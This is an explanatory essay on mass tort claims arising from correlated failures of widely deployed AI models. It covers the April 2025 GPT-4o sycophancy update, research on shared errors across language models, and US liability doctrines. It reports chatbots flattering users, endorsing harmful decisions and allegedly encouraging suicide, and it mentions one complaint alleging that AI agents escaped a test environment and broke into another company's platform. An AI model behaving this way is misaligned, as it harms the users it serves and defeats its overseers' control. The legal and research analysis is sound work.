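# Mass Tort Claims for the Correlated Failures of One Widely Deployed AI Model

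## How one model's failure injures many people at once

A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can claim damages. Most torts involve a handful of people, as when a driver runs a red light or a surgeon operates on the wrong knee. A mass tort injures many people through one product or one course of conduct. Asbestos, the Dalkon Shield contraceptive, the painkiller Vioxx and prescription opioids all led to mass torts in the United States, and the asbestos cases have run for decades. Europe has had such disasters too, most notably thalidomide, but for a long time its courts had fewer ways to hear victims' claims together.

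Artificial intelligence (AI) models could lead to mass torts because a few companies supply them to very large numbers of people. The company that trains a model is its developer. A deployer builds the model into a product or service, or uses it on other people, as an employer does when it screens job applicants. Models sometimes behave in ways that their developers did not intend or that their users could not reasonably expect. Such behaviour is an alignment failure when it arises from how the developer trained the model. Correlated failures are failures in many places that tend to occur together because they share a cause, which here is the model.

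### One set of weights

The behaviour of a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, depends on its weights, which are billions of numbers that the developer adjusts during training and then leaves unchanged until the next version. People who use a hosted model don't receive their own copies. The developer loads the same weights onto as many servers as the traffic requires, and each message goes to whichever server is free. If a training run goes wrong, everyone who uses the model is therefore using the faulty version once the developer has switched its servers to the new weights. A bad batch of brake pads, by contrast, endangers only some drivers, because the factory has usually made good batches as well.

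The effect extends beyond the developer's own app, because deployers send requests to the same models through a programming interface (API). OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an update of 28 May 2026 that changed GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT and the API together. Some deployers can delay such changes by requesting a version with a fixed date, which keeps the old behaviour until they choose to switch. *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, reports that a March 2025 update to GPT-4o went immediately to ChatGPT and to the API's "latest" setting, with a dated version to follow some weeks later. When a model's weights can be downloaded, every copy carries the same flaws, but the developer cannot repair or withdraw the copies already on other people's machines.

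Two people who type the same question into models with identical weights can get different answers. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) describes a language model as mapping a prompt and its context to a distribution over possible outputs. The weights set the odds of each reply, and the software normally draws one reply at random according to those odds. Inputs also vary, because few people type the same question after the same conversation.

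All users of a model are exposed to the same disposition. Suppose training has made a model too ready to agree. One user reads that her hopeless business plan is brilliant and invests her savings in it. Another reads that he is right to stop taking his medicine. A third asks for a soup recipe and notices nothing. The first user's injury is financial, the second's is bodily, and the third has none. In a lawsuit, what the developer did in training is the same for every claimant, but the court must determine separately what the model wrote to each claimant and what that claimant then did.

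### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

OpenAI described the best-documented example of a faulty update in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published within days of the event, and then at greater length in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Sycophancy here means excessively flattering or agreeing with the user.

OpenAI had already made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since launching it in ChatGPT in May 2024. Each involved reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to prompts, a set of reward signals scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The developer chooses the signals and how much each one counts. The April update combined several changes, meant among other things to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them was a new reward signal based on users'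 thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that users' ratings probably added to the sycophancy because people tend to reward agreement. The resulting model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the effect worse.

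Several layers of testing failed to catch this. The automated evaluations of the model's behaviour generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who talked to the model before launch said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were not specifically checking for sycophancy, and OpenAI had no evaluation that measured it before deployment. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the good test results and decided to launch, which it later called the wrong decision.

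OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday. The release notes, which the technology site BGR reproduced, described "subtle changes" to the way the model responds. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before every conversation, to reduce the worst of the behaviour. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. On Tuesday Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that free users had the old version back and that paying users would follow. His post appears in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025).

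At the time, OpenAI said 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. It did not estimate in either of its accounts how many of them encountered the faulty version or how many were harmed, so the episode is better evidence of how a flaw spreads than of the injuries that follow. (People have since sued over GPT-4o, but their complaints cover much more than these few days.) Only OpenAI has explained the cause, and it offered that explanation as provisional. Its admissions about testing are easier to believe because they reflect badly on the company. Because OpenAI controls the weights centrally, the mistake reached ChatGPT's users in about two days, but OpenAI could also withdraw it within the week. A manufacturer could not recall defective brake pads that quickly.

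That withdrawal was quick because people noticed the flattery, which is fairly easy to spot when millions of users compare screenshots. A model might give slightly bad advice about drug interactions for months before anyone noticed.

### Ten million users and two kinds of risk

To see how a shared cause affects the number of victims, suppose a hypothetical model has 10 million users, each with a 0.1% risk of injury in a year.

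In case A the injuries are independent. The average number of victims is 10,000,000 × 0.001 = 10,000 a year. The standard deviation, which measures how far the yearly figure typically strays from the average, is √(10,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.999), or about 100. The number of victims is therefore between 9,800 and 10,200 in nearly every year.

In case B, there is a 1% chance each year of a single failure that injures 10% of all users, and otherwise nobody is hurt. The average is again 10,000 injuries a year (0.01 × 1,000,000), but the standard deviation is 1,000,000 × √(0.01 × 0.99), or about 99,500.

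| | Case A: independent injuries | Case B: one shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk to each user | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Average victims a year | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Standard deviation | about 100 | about 99,500 |
| Victims in an ordinary year | about 10,000 | 0 |
| Victims in the worst year in a hundred | about 10,200 | 1,000,000 |

A user who cares only about her own safety has no reason to prefer one case to the other, and she would not easily detect the difference. In case B, the correlation between any two users' injuries is only about 0.1, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that they are always hurt together. Across 10 million people, this weak correlation is enough to multiply the standard deviation of the total number of injuries by a thousand.

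The developer can also learn more from experience in case A, where it sees thousands of injuries every year and can find out what causes them. In case B, there is a 90% chance that ten years pass without a single victim (0.99^10 ≈ 0.904), so the developer, its customers and its insurers would learn very little from a clean record of that length. Real models presumably produce both a steady number of unrelated errors and, occasionally, a failure like the April update's but on a more dangerous subject.

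### Whether using different models would help

One remedy is to spread people over several models. Suppose that two developers each serve half of the 10 million users in case B, and that each model has an independent 1% chance of a failure that injures a tenth of its users. The average number of victims stays at 10,000, but the standard deviation falls to about 70,400, and the chance of a million victims in one year drops from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. The chance of at least one failure nearly doubles, but each failure injures half as many people. With ten independent models, the standard deviation would be about 31,500.

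All of this assumes that failures are independent. In an algorithmic monoculture, many decisions depend on the same model, or on models so similar that they fail together. The first large measurement of this among language models was discouraging. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used three datasets: the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard, and the ratings that 20 models gave to 1,800 pairings of a résumé with a job description. Two accurate models will agree most of the time because both are right, so the researchers counted how often two models picked the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong.

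When two models both answered a Helm question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question has three wrong options, so random choices among them would have matched 33% of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, models agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more. Accurate models also had more correlated errors than weak ones, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for company and architecture. That is more worrying for anyone who hopes to diversify, because people most want to use the accurate models.

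How surprising this is depends on the baseline. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) point out in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that random choice is a crude baseline because it ignores how hard the questions are. Suppose two models each answer 80% of questions correctly. If their errors were independent and all questions were equally hard, both would be wrong on 4% of them (0.2 × 0.2). If instead half the questions are easy, with a 5% error rate, and half are hard, with a 35% error rate, each model still scores 80%, but both are wrong on 6.25%. An analyst who ignored difficulty would report a correlation, even though on any given question one model's error doesn't make the other's more likely.

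Jo and colleagues therefore reanalysed the Helm and Hugging Face data with a method from educational testing that estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each question. Much of the apparent correlation went away, and for some pairs it turned slightly negative. But the correction has a trap in it. The method infers difficulty from the answers of the models themselves, so if all the models are alike, a blind spot that they share looks like a hard question. When the researchers ran the analysis on OpenAI's models only, these seemed unrelated to each other. As they added other companies' models to the data, the correlation among OpenAI's models reappeared. They also prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any amount of agreement. Their verdict is that the Helm data cannot settle the matter, while the Hugging Face data do contain some monoculture, since models there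 cluster by who made them. (Nikhil Garg is an author of both papers, so this is more a revision than a quarrel.)

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) found a correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events. Part of this correlation comes from the way error is measured, as the forecast minus the outcome, because the outcome is the same for all three models. Two forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors even if they shared no real flaw. Comparing 0.77 with a baseline of zero would therefore overstate how much the models' flaws overlap.

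One solution is to measure difficulty without using the models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, on items that 100 people had already labelled, and used disagreement among the people to measure difficulty. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so by a standard formula the nine models were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. On the main dataset, the panel's majority vote was right 22 percentage points less often than that of nine independent judges would have been, and difficulty explained only 6.8% of that shortfall. A finer grading of difficulty explained more, up to about a third on one of the three datasets. Items that are hard for people may not be the ones that are hard for models, so these results don't rule out the objection, but they make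 it unlikely that difficulty alone explains the correlated errors.

For the number of victims the dispute matters less than it might seem. A person who puts a hard medical question to three chatbots and gets the same dangerous answer from each is no safer because the question was hard. What counts is how often the models fail together, for whatever reason. (The reason does matter to fault, since it bears on whether the developer could have done better.)

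Joint failure is also harder to infer from pairs of models than most of this research assumes. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that for three or more models, the correlations between pairs do not determine how often all of them fail at once. In a simple version of the argument, all m models fail together with probability π, and otherwise each fails independently with probability α. The chance that all fail is then π + (1 − π)α^m. Adding models shrinks the second term towards zero but does not change π. Chen tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 5.2% of the problems, while a statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. That 5.2% is only 17 problems, and the best model scored 84%, so a strict automatic grader may have inflated the count. Still, the result resembles case B, with the whole market in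 place of one model.

Choosing a different brand of model does not reliably make errors independent either. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested 15 models with downloadable weights on true and false claims, reading each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families cut the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly under a second method of reading the verdicts. For example, if each of two models accepts 20% of false claims, both accept 4% when their errors are independent, about 9.8% at a correlation of 0.36, and about 8.2% at 0.26. Choosing a more accurate model would help more than choosing one from a different family.

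Some contrary evidence shows that models can be modestly independent of one another, though one has to measure that independence to find it. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports almost no correlation (0.12) between the deviations of Claude and Gemini across 62 tasks, although a group of weaker models in the same comparison correlated at 0.90. Tieman and Markou measured the diversity of 38 models from the way they construct their answers. Groups of five chosen for that diversity gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable groups.

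Shared training data is one likely reason that rival companies' models fail alike. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) considers a rare group of people who happen to be missing from a dataset. Every model trained on that dataset may get the group wrong, however accurate it is otherwise. Retraining with a different random start does not help, because the information is missing from the data, so the only remedy is more data. Commercial pressure may be another reason. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of 11 models from several developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did. When shown online posts by people who other readers thought had behaved badly, the models cleared the poster in 51% of cases on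 average. In experiments with 1,604 participants, sycophantic replies left people surer that they were in the right and less willing to make amends, and the participants rated those replies as better.

This last study is more relevant to mass torts than the quiz questions are, because it measures the misbehaviour itself. It also suggests that a second provider would have protected its users from the April 2025 update, which was one company's mistake, but would have protected them much less from the ordinary level of sycophancy, which several companies had reached separately by training on what users like.

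Using several models instead of one can reduce accuracy. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that a monoculture can be as accurate as a mixture of models, or more accurate. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the best of 15 models answered 90.5% of questions about Colombian law correctly, while a majority vote of all 15 was right only 84.3% of the time, because the models that erred tended to choose the same wrong option. Moving half the population to a worse model would reduce the harm in the worst year but increase the average harm per year.

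### What a tort claim is for

Tort law offers each injured person a claim against whoever wronged them, whether one model caused the injuries or several did. The claim has two main purposes. The first is to compensate the injured person by putting her, as far as money can, where she would have been without the wrong. Damages cover losses such as medical bills and lost earnings, and often pain and suffering. The second is deterrence. A company that expects to pay for the injuries it causes has a reason to spend money on preventing them, up to the point where a further precaution costs more than the harm it would avert. Many legal philosophers would add that a wrongdoer owes repair to the person wronged, whatever the effect on incentives.

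Damages usually compensate victims and deter the developer with the same payment, but either can happen without the other, since a public fund could pay victims at no cost to the developer and a fine could punish the developer without compensating anyone. Tort law also relies on injured people to bring claims. They have to realise that a model caused their loss, decide that a claim is worth the trouble, and prove it. A person who has lost $300 to bad advice will rarely sue alone, and if a million people each lose $300 and none of them sues, the developer pays nothing for $300 million of harm.

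Case B makes both deterrence and compensation harder. The developer most likely goes for years without paying anyone, so only the prospect of having to pay can deter it. If the failure does happen, a million people want compensation from the same company in the same year.

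## When a model's misbehaviour counts as a legal wrong

A model can behave badly without anyone having committed a tort. The injured person has to show that someone broke a legal duty, and in the United States most of these duties come from state common law, which judges have developed case by case. Plaintiffs who sue over chatbots usually plead negligence, product liability and violation of a consumer protection statute together, because if one claim fails, another may survive.

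### Negligence in training, testing and release

Suppose a chatbot tells a man he was right to stop taking his medicine, and he ends up in hospital. To win a negligence claim against the developer, he must prove that it owed him a duty of reasonable care, that it breached that duty, and that the breach caused an injury for which the law gives damages.

Whether care was reasonable depends partly on what more care would have cost. Under Judge Learned Hand's 1947 formula, a defendant is careless if it omits a precaution that costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the harm. Suppose each injury in case B costs $300. The expected harm is 0.01 × 1,000,000 × $300, or $3 million a year, so a $1 million evaluation that halves the risk is worth buying because it prevents $1.5 million of expected harm. The evaluation would not seem worth buying if a court considered only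 one of the model's 10 million users, whose expected loss is 30 cents a year (0.001 × $300). A court therefore has to count everyone the precaution would have protected, even if only one of them is suing.

Jurors seldom do this arithmetic. They mostly hear what the company knew and did. Plaintiffs could show them OpenAI's own account of the April 2025 update, in which the company said that a new reward signal probably added to the sycophancy, that no evaluation measured sycophancy, and that it launched the update despite testers' unease. OpenAI could answer that it ran several layers of tests and most looked good. Plaintiffs in other cases allege worse. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) describes a claim by the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after allegedly receiving encouragement from ChatGPT, that OpenAI compressed months of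 safety evaluation of GPT-4o into one week to launch a day before a Google model.

Working to reduce a model's errors can also help a developer win in court. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a radio host sued in Georgia because ChatGPT had invented a lawsuit accusing him of embezzlement. The judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel reports that one reason was the company's extensive work to reduce such inventions.

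A flaw that nobody knew how to prevent is a harder case. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues that negligence law does not cover such a flaw, because a court cannot identify a precaution that the developer failed to take. Ramakrishnan disagrees, arguing that releasing a model despite a substantial remaining risk can itself be careless. That seems right in principle, since a developer that cannot remove a bad disposition can still delay release. But Ramakrishnan concedes that judges sometimes dismiss such claims before they reach a jury, out of deference to social norms or other branches of government.

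Developers may also argue that they could not have foreseen the particular reply that caused the harm. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, takes seriously the answer that alignment failures are foreseeable as a class even when single instances are not. That answer is strong when every copy of a model has the same flaw, because the developer only has to foresee the disposition. Yao adds that it establishes a duty of care but does not settle how to divide the blame among several parties.

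Negligence law mainly protects people's bodies and property. It usually doesn't compensate what lawyers call pure economic loss, such as that of the woman who put her savings into a hopeless business because the same model praised it. Ramakrishnan would extend the duty to models that behave like fraudsters, and cites a 2023 decision in which New York's highest court let fraud victims sue a bank for negligently supervising the employee who defrauded them. Even under that rule, the woman would struggle to recover her money, since flattery is not normally fraud. The same flaw can therefore support some users' claims but not others'.

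### Product liability and the design of a model

Product liability depends on the condition of the thing sold. Strict product liability took hold in the mid-twentieth century, when mass production had put manufacturing methods beyond the understanding of ordinary buyers (Sharkey, 2024, *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*). A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's own blueprint, such as a hairline crack that makes a glass bottle explode, while a design defect is an unreasonable danger in the blueprint itself. A seller can also be liable for failing to warn of risks that are not obvious.

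Courts generally understand a manufacturing defect as a flaw in a particular item, as Ramakrishnan points out, so an alignment failure does not fit the category well, because every copy of the model's weights is the same. A plaintiff would still like to use the category, because liability for manufacturing defects is strict, which means the developer is liable however careful it was. The plaintiff could argue that the model departed from what its developer intended. But the weights result from the data, rewards and tests the developer chose, so they are the design even if they differ from that intention. A manufacturing defect in a model would be something like a file corrupted on its way to one server, which would affect only the users whose messages went there.

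Courts use two main tests for a design defect. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a foreseeable way. The Raine family pleads this test, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). Under the risk-utility test, a product is defective if the dangers of its design outweigh the benefits. In 1998 the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers that publishes influential summaries of the law, adopted the most demanding version of this test, which requires the plaintiff to identify a reasonable alternative design. Sharkey notes that few states have adopted that version, though most use some form of risk-utility.

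Many of the chatbot cases are in California, which allows both the risk-benefit test and the consumer-expectations test. Since *Barker v. Lull* (1978), a plaintiff using the risk-benefit test need only prove that the design caused the injury, and the manufacturer must then justify the design. Since *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the consumer-expectations test applies only where people know from everyday experience how safely a product should perform. Most people would expect a chatbot not to encourage suicide, but hardly anyone has a settled expectation of how agreeable it can safely be.

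For the April update, the alternative design is easy to find because it was the previous version of the same model. To challenge the ordinary level of sycophancy, the plaintiff would need to show that a less agreeable model could have kept most of its usefulness, and the developer would reply that people prefer the agreeable one, as the participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments did. The law firm newsletter *Can Social Media or AI Be a Defective Product?* (McGuireWoods, 2026) raises the same difficulty, that a "safer" algorithm may simply be a less effective one. The fair comparison is between the two versions, and a developer should not be able to defend a bad reward signal by pointing to everything else the model does well.

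A failure-to-warn claim depends on what the developer knew or should have known. A developer cannot warn of a flaw that no reasonable test would have revealed, but its duty continues after release. Sharkey explains that a seller who later learns of a substantial danger may have to tell its customers. An AI developer can do this more easily than most sellers because it can show a notice to every user of its own app the same day, although people who use the model through a deployer's product may never see it.

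Product liability also presupposes that a product has reached someone. In a November 2026 complaint described below, campaign groups allege that hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment in July and broke into another company's platform. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence covers such internal accidents at a developer, but that product liability may not.

### Garcia and the question of whether a chatbot is a product

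Courts have traditionally applied strict product liability to physical goods and not to services or ideas. The first important ruling on a chatbot came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, shot himself moments after a Character.AI chatbot playing a figure from *Game of Thrones* urged him to "come home" to it. Garcia sued the company, its two founders and Google. On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in Orlando, Florida, refused to dismiss most of the claims. At this stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so she decided only that Garcia's case was legally possible.

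*Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts* (Rinkerman, 2026) goes through Conway's order claim by claim. Conway held that Character.AI was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". She also let the claims for negligence, failure to warn and deceptive practices go ahead. On negligence, she reasoned that the defendants had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app.

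The distinction between the app and the ideas in it matters for alignment failures because a sycophantic model injures people only through its words. According to a commentary reposted as Libertarian Guide's *AI, Free Speech, and Duty*, the product claims in *Garcia* survived because they concerned the lack of age checks and of controls over indecent content, not what the chatbot wrote. If other courts read *Garcia* that narrowly, most alignment failures fall outside product liability. A plaintiff would answer that the developer built the sycophancy into the weights before any conversation took place. The correlation between failures supports this argument, because a model that praises business plans, medical decisions and conspiracy theories alike is not expressing a view about any of them, and its readiness to agree looks more like a property of the product.

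*Garcia* is also a weak precedent. Conway refused to let the defendants appeal early, and the case settled in January 2026. *The Listener's First Amendment* stresses that she treated the app as a product without finally ruling that it is one, and that no appellate court has reviewed her decision.

Judges in the litigation over social media and teenagers' mental health disagree about whether the platforms are products. In October 2023 Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who oversees the California state cases, ruled that they are not, but let the plaintiffs sue for negligence. The federal court handling the parallel cases instead considered how each feature functions, whether or not it is tangible, and in March 2025, McGuireWoods reports, allowed claims of negligent design to proceed. In the European Union, software is a product by statute. The product label may matter less than it appears to for people harmed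 by a model, because they can sue for negligence either way. Without it, though, they lose the consumer-expectations test and have to prove carelessness.

The cases against OpenAI have not yet settled when a model's misbehaviour counts as a legal wrong. In April 2026 Richard Seeborg, a federal judge in California, refused to dismiss or pause a suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that the dispute was about overlap with related state cases.

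### Deceptive and unfair practices

Every state has a statute against deceptive or unfair business practices. These statutes suit cases about a shared flaw, because the company usually told everyone the same things about its product. In *Garcia*, the plaintiff alleged deception because some characters insisted they were real people and others carried labels such as "Therapist".

State attorneys general can sue under these statutes on behalf of the public, often without proving each person's injury. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states filed separate but coordinated suits on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) analyses these eight suits, in which the states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims of safety, particularly to parents. The states also cite some models' sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users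 to keep them engaged.

The remedies may do little for victims, however. California's Unfair Competition Law, for instance, allows injunctions and the return of money but not damages, so the hospitalised man would need another claim to recover his medical costs. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) avoids this problem because it seeks court orders against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. A claim of deception also depends on what the company promised, so a developer can reduce the risk of such a claim by promising less, without making the model any safer.

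### Free speech, Section 230, misuse and terms of use

Developers argue that a chatbot's output is speech, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects. Their best precedent is a 1991 case in which two people needed liver transplants after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*. A federal appeals court ruled for the publisher, holding that product liability does not extend to the ideas in a book and that the publisher had no duty to check them. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* (Tone, 2026) uses the case to argue for caution about liability for AI. However, the court distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which it likened to a compass, and suggested that software that fails to do its job might also be a product. A chatbot that tells someone which mushrooms are safe has something in common with both the book and the charts.

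Conway allowed Character Technologies to invoke its users' right to receive speech but declined at that stage to hold that the output was speech. The Tech Justice Law Project, which represents Garcia and so has an interest in a broad reading of the ruling, says Conway drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's doubts about whether the First Amendment covers algorithmic output when no human is involved. In the social media litigation, a court rejected the free speech defence after a trial of Meta and YouTube by separating liability for design from liability for content, according to Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation*.

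Section 230, a 1996 federal statute, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. Here too, courts have distinguished claims about a service's design from claims about the content it carries. In a January order, Kuhl (2026) refused to reconsider the point for Meta and referred the company to her 2023 ruling. A chatbot's developer has a weaker Section 230 argument than Meta because its own model composes the text. Its argument might be stronger where the model merely repeats a web page.

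Misuse is a more promising defence when a user meant to do harm. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI argues in a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. Product law generally makes sellers responsible for misuse they could foresee, and most states reduce damages by the plaintiff's own share of fault. Ramakrishnan worries that if the law went further and made a developer pay whenever someone misused a piece of code, the developer would stop its model from writing that code for anyone. But the man who asked about his medicine was using the chatbot as its developer expected, so misuse is a poor defence to most alignment failures.

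Terms of use and disclaimers have had some success as a defence. In *Walters*, the court found that a reasonable reader would not have taken ChatGPT's story as fact. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, shows that this finding depended heavily on the reader, a journalist named Riehl, who had seen ChatGPT invent things before and discovered the error within 90 minutes. A psychotic user may believe every word despite the disclaimer, so the defence has to be argued person by person even though everyone saw the same notice. Courts are also reluctant to let a seller of consumer goods contract out of liability for bodily injury, and terms do not normally bind people who never agreed to them, such as a bystander shot by a user.

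### Inferring carelessness from the behaviour itself

Proving carelessness inside an AI company is expensive. The evidence is in the company's files, and many of the experts who could interpret it have worked for a developer, own shares in one or depend on one for access to its models. Ramakrishnan therefore proposes a malfunction doctrine. If a model behaves egregiously, for example by encouraging a user to kill himself or by confirming a psychotic person's delusions, the behaviour alone would entitle the plaintiff to put the question of carelessness to a jury and would allow the jury to decide it in her favour. She would still have to prove causation.

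The idea adapts an old rule called *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself". If a barrel falls out of a warehouse window onto a passer-by, the jury may infer that someone in the warehouse was careless, because barrels don't ordinarily fall out of windows unless someone is. Ramakrishnan suggests defining a malfunction either as conduct that would be a serious and injurious legal wrong, such as a crime, if a human did it, or as conduct that violates a clear expectation of safety. A judge could go further than allowing the inference and require the developer to prove that it took reasonable care.

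Ramakrishnan argues that such behaviour is strong evidence of a lapse: either the developer failed to use a test that would have revealed the danger, or it knew of the danger and released the model anyway. Unlike strict liability, the doctrine leaves a careful developer with a defence, so developers still have some reason to take care even when the damages would exceed their assets. The drawback is that plaintiffs who can win without investigating may investigate less, and so reveal less about how developers make decisions. Ramakrishnan accepts this drawback, partly because it seems unfair to make an injured person finance research for everyone else. The early complaints against OpenAI are also full of detail about its conduct, no doubt because such detail can increase the damages.

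Wide deployment also makes it harder to infer carelessness from a single failure. Suppose a careful developer's model produces an egregious reply once in 10 million conversations, and a careless developer's once in a million. Over a billion conversations, the careful developer will have about 100 failures and the careless one about 1,000. A jury that hears of only one failure learns almost nothing about which kind of developer it is dealing with, because both would have had at least one. The inference is much stronger when the jury can compare the number of failures with the number of conversations, or see that the same failure can be reproduced on demand. The doctrine therefore fits a correlated failure better than an isolated one, provided that courts admit evidence of what happened to other users.

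### When a deployer has fine-tuned the model

Many people use a model through a product that its developer did not make, and the deployer may have fine-tuned the model (trained it further on its own data). Under American product law, a component supplier is liable if the component itself was defective, or if the supplier took a substantial part in building it into the finished product and that integration caused the defect. The seller of the finished product is usually liable too. In *Garcia*, Conway accepted that Google could be liable as a component maker, based on allegations that it had contributed technology and helped integrate its models into the app.

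Suppose a telehealth company fine-tunes a general model, and the fine-tuned model endorses a patient's decision to stop medication in 2% of test conversations. An expert can put the same questions to the original model. If it also gives the bad answer 2% of the time, the flaw came from the developer, and other deployers' customers are probably at risk too. If it gives the bad answer only 0.1% of the time, the fine-tuning is the likely cause, and the deployer is the natural defendant. Flaws in the original model and the effects of fine-tuning will often interact, as when seemingly harmless fine-tuning weakens an already fragile safeguard, and a jury would then have to apportion fault between the developer and the deployer.

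A developer may still be liable when someone else made the last change to the model. Sharkey relies on *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries*, in which the Supreme Court held that the maker of a turbine could have a duty to warn about asbestos parts that others added later. The case arose under maritime law, so state courts need not follow it. By analogy, the maker of an image generator who learns that people are fine-tuning it to produce child abuse material may have to warn or build in safeguards. Ramakrishnan doubts that product liability will always apply when developers give away their models' weights, so some plaintiffs may have to rely on negligence instead.

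Yao notes that a California statute, AB 316, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from using its autonomous operation as a standalone defence. A federal appeals court took a similar view in August 2026, Techdirt reports, holding that under the federal hacking statute a person, not the AI agent, gains access to a computer, though it is difficult to work out which person.

### What a rollback proves in court

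OpenAI withdrew its faulty update within days, but plaintiffs in federal court mostly cannot use such a withdrawal as an admission of fault. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence excludes later safety measures as proof of negligence, of a defect or of the need for a warning, because companies might otherwise hesitate to make repairs. Plaintiffs may still use the withdrawal for other purposes, such as showing that a safer version was feasible if the developer denies it. In California's courts, since *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), plaintiffs may also use a later repair to prove a defect in a strict liability claim, though not to prove negligence.

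The federal rule covers only measures that came after the injury, so it applies to a person hurt on the Sunday before the rollback. Someone hurt a month later because a deployer was still requesting the faulty version by its date can show the jury that the developer had already repaired its own app. That is powerful evidence that the developer knew of the danger and could have warned the deployer. Several federal appeals courts treat an investigation after an accident as distinct from the repair, so the jury may hear a developer's published statement that launching was the wrong decision even when it does not hear about the rollback.

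Even if a court admits evidence of a rollback, that evidence proves little about what the developer knew at launch and nothing about whether the flaw injured a particular person. A quick rollback also helps the defence, because it limits the number of victims and makes punitive damages harder to justify.

### Legislation and pre-emption

State legislatures have mostly adjusted existing law instead of replacing it. AB 316 removes one defence. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the largest developers to publish or disclose their safety protocols. Neither act gives injured people a new claim for damages, but a plaintiff could cite a developer's failure to follow its own protocol as evidence of carelessness.

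The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and create a federal claim for the harm they cause. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would instead shield developers from some suits over tools used by professionals, if the developers disclose enough about their models.

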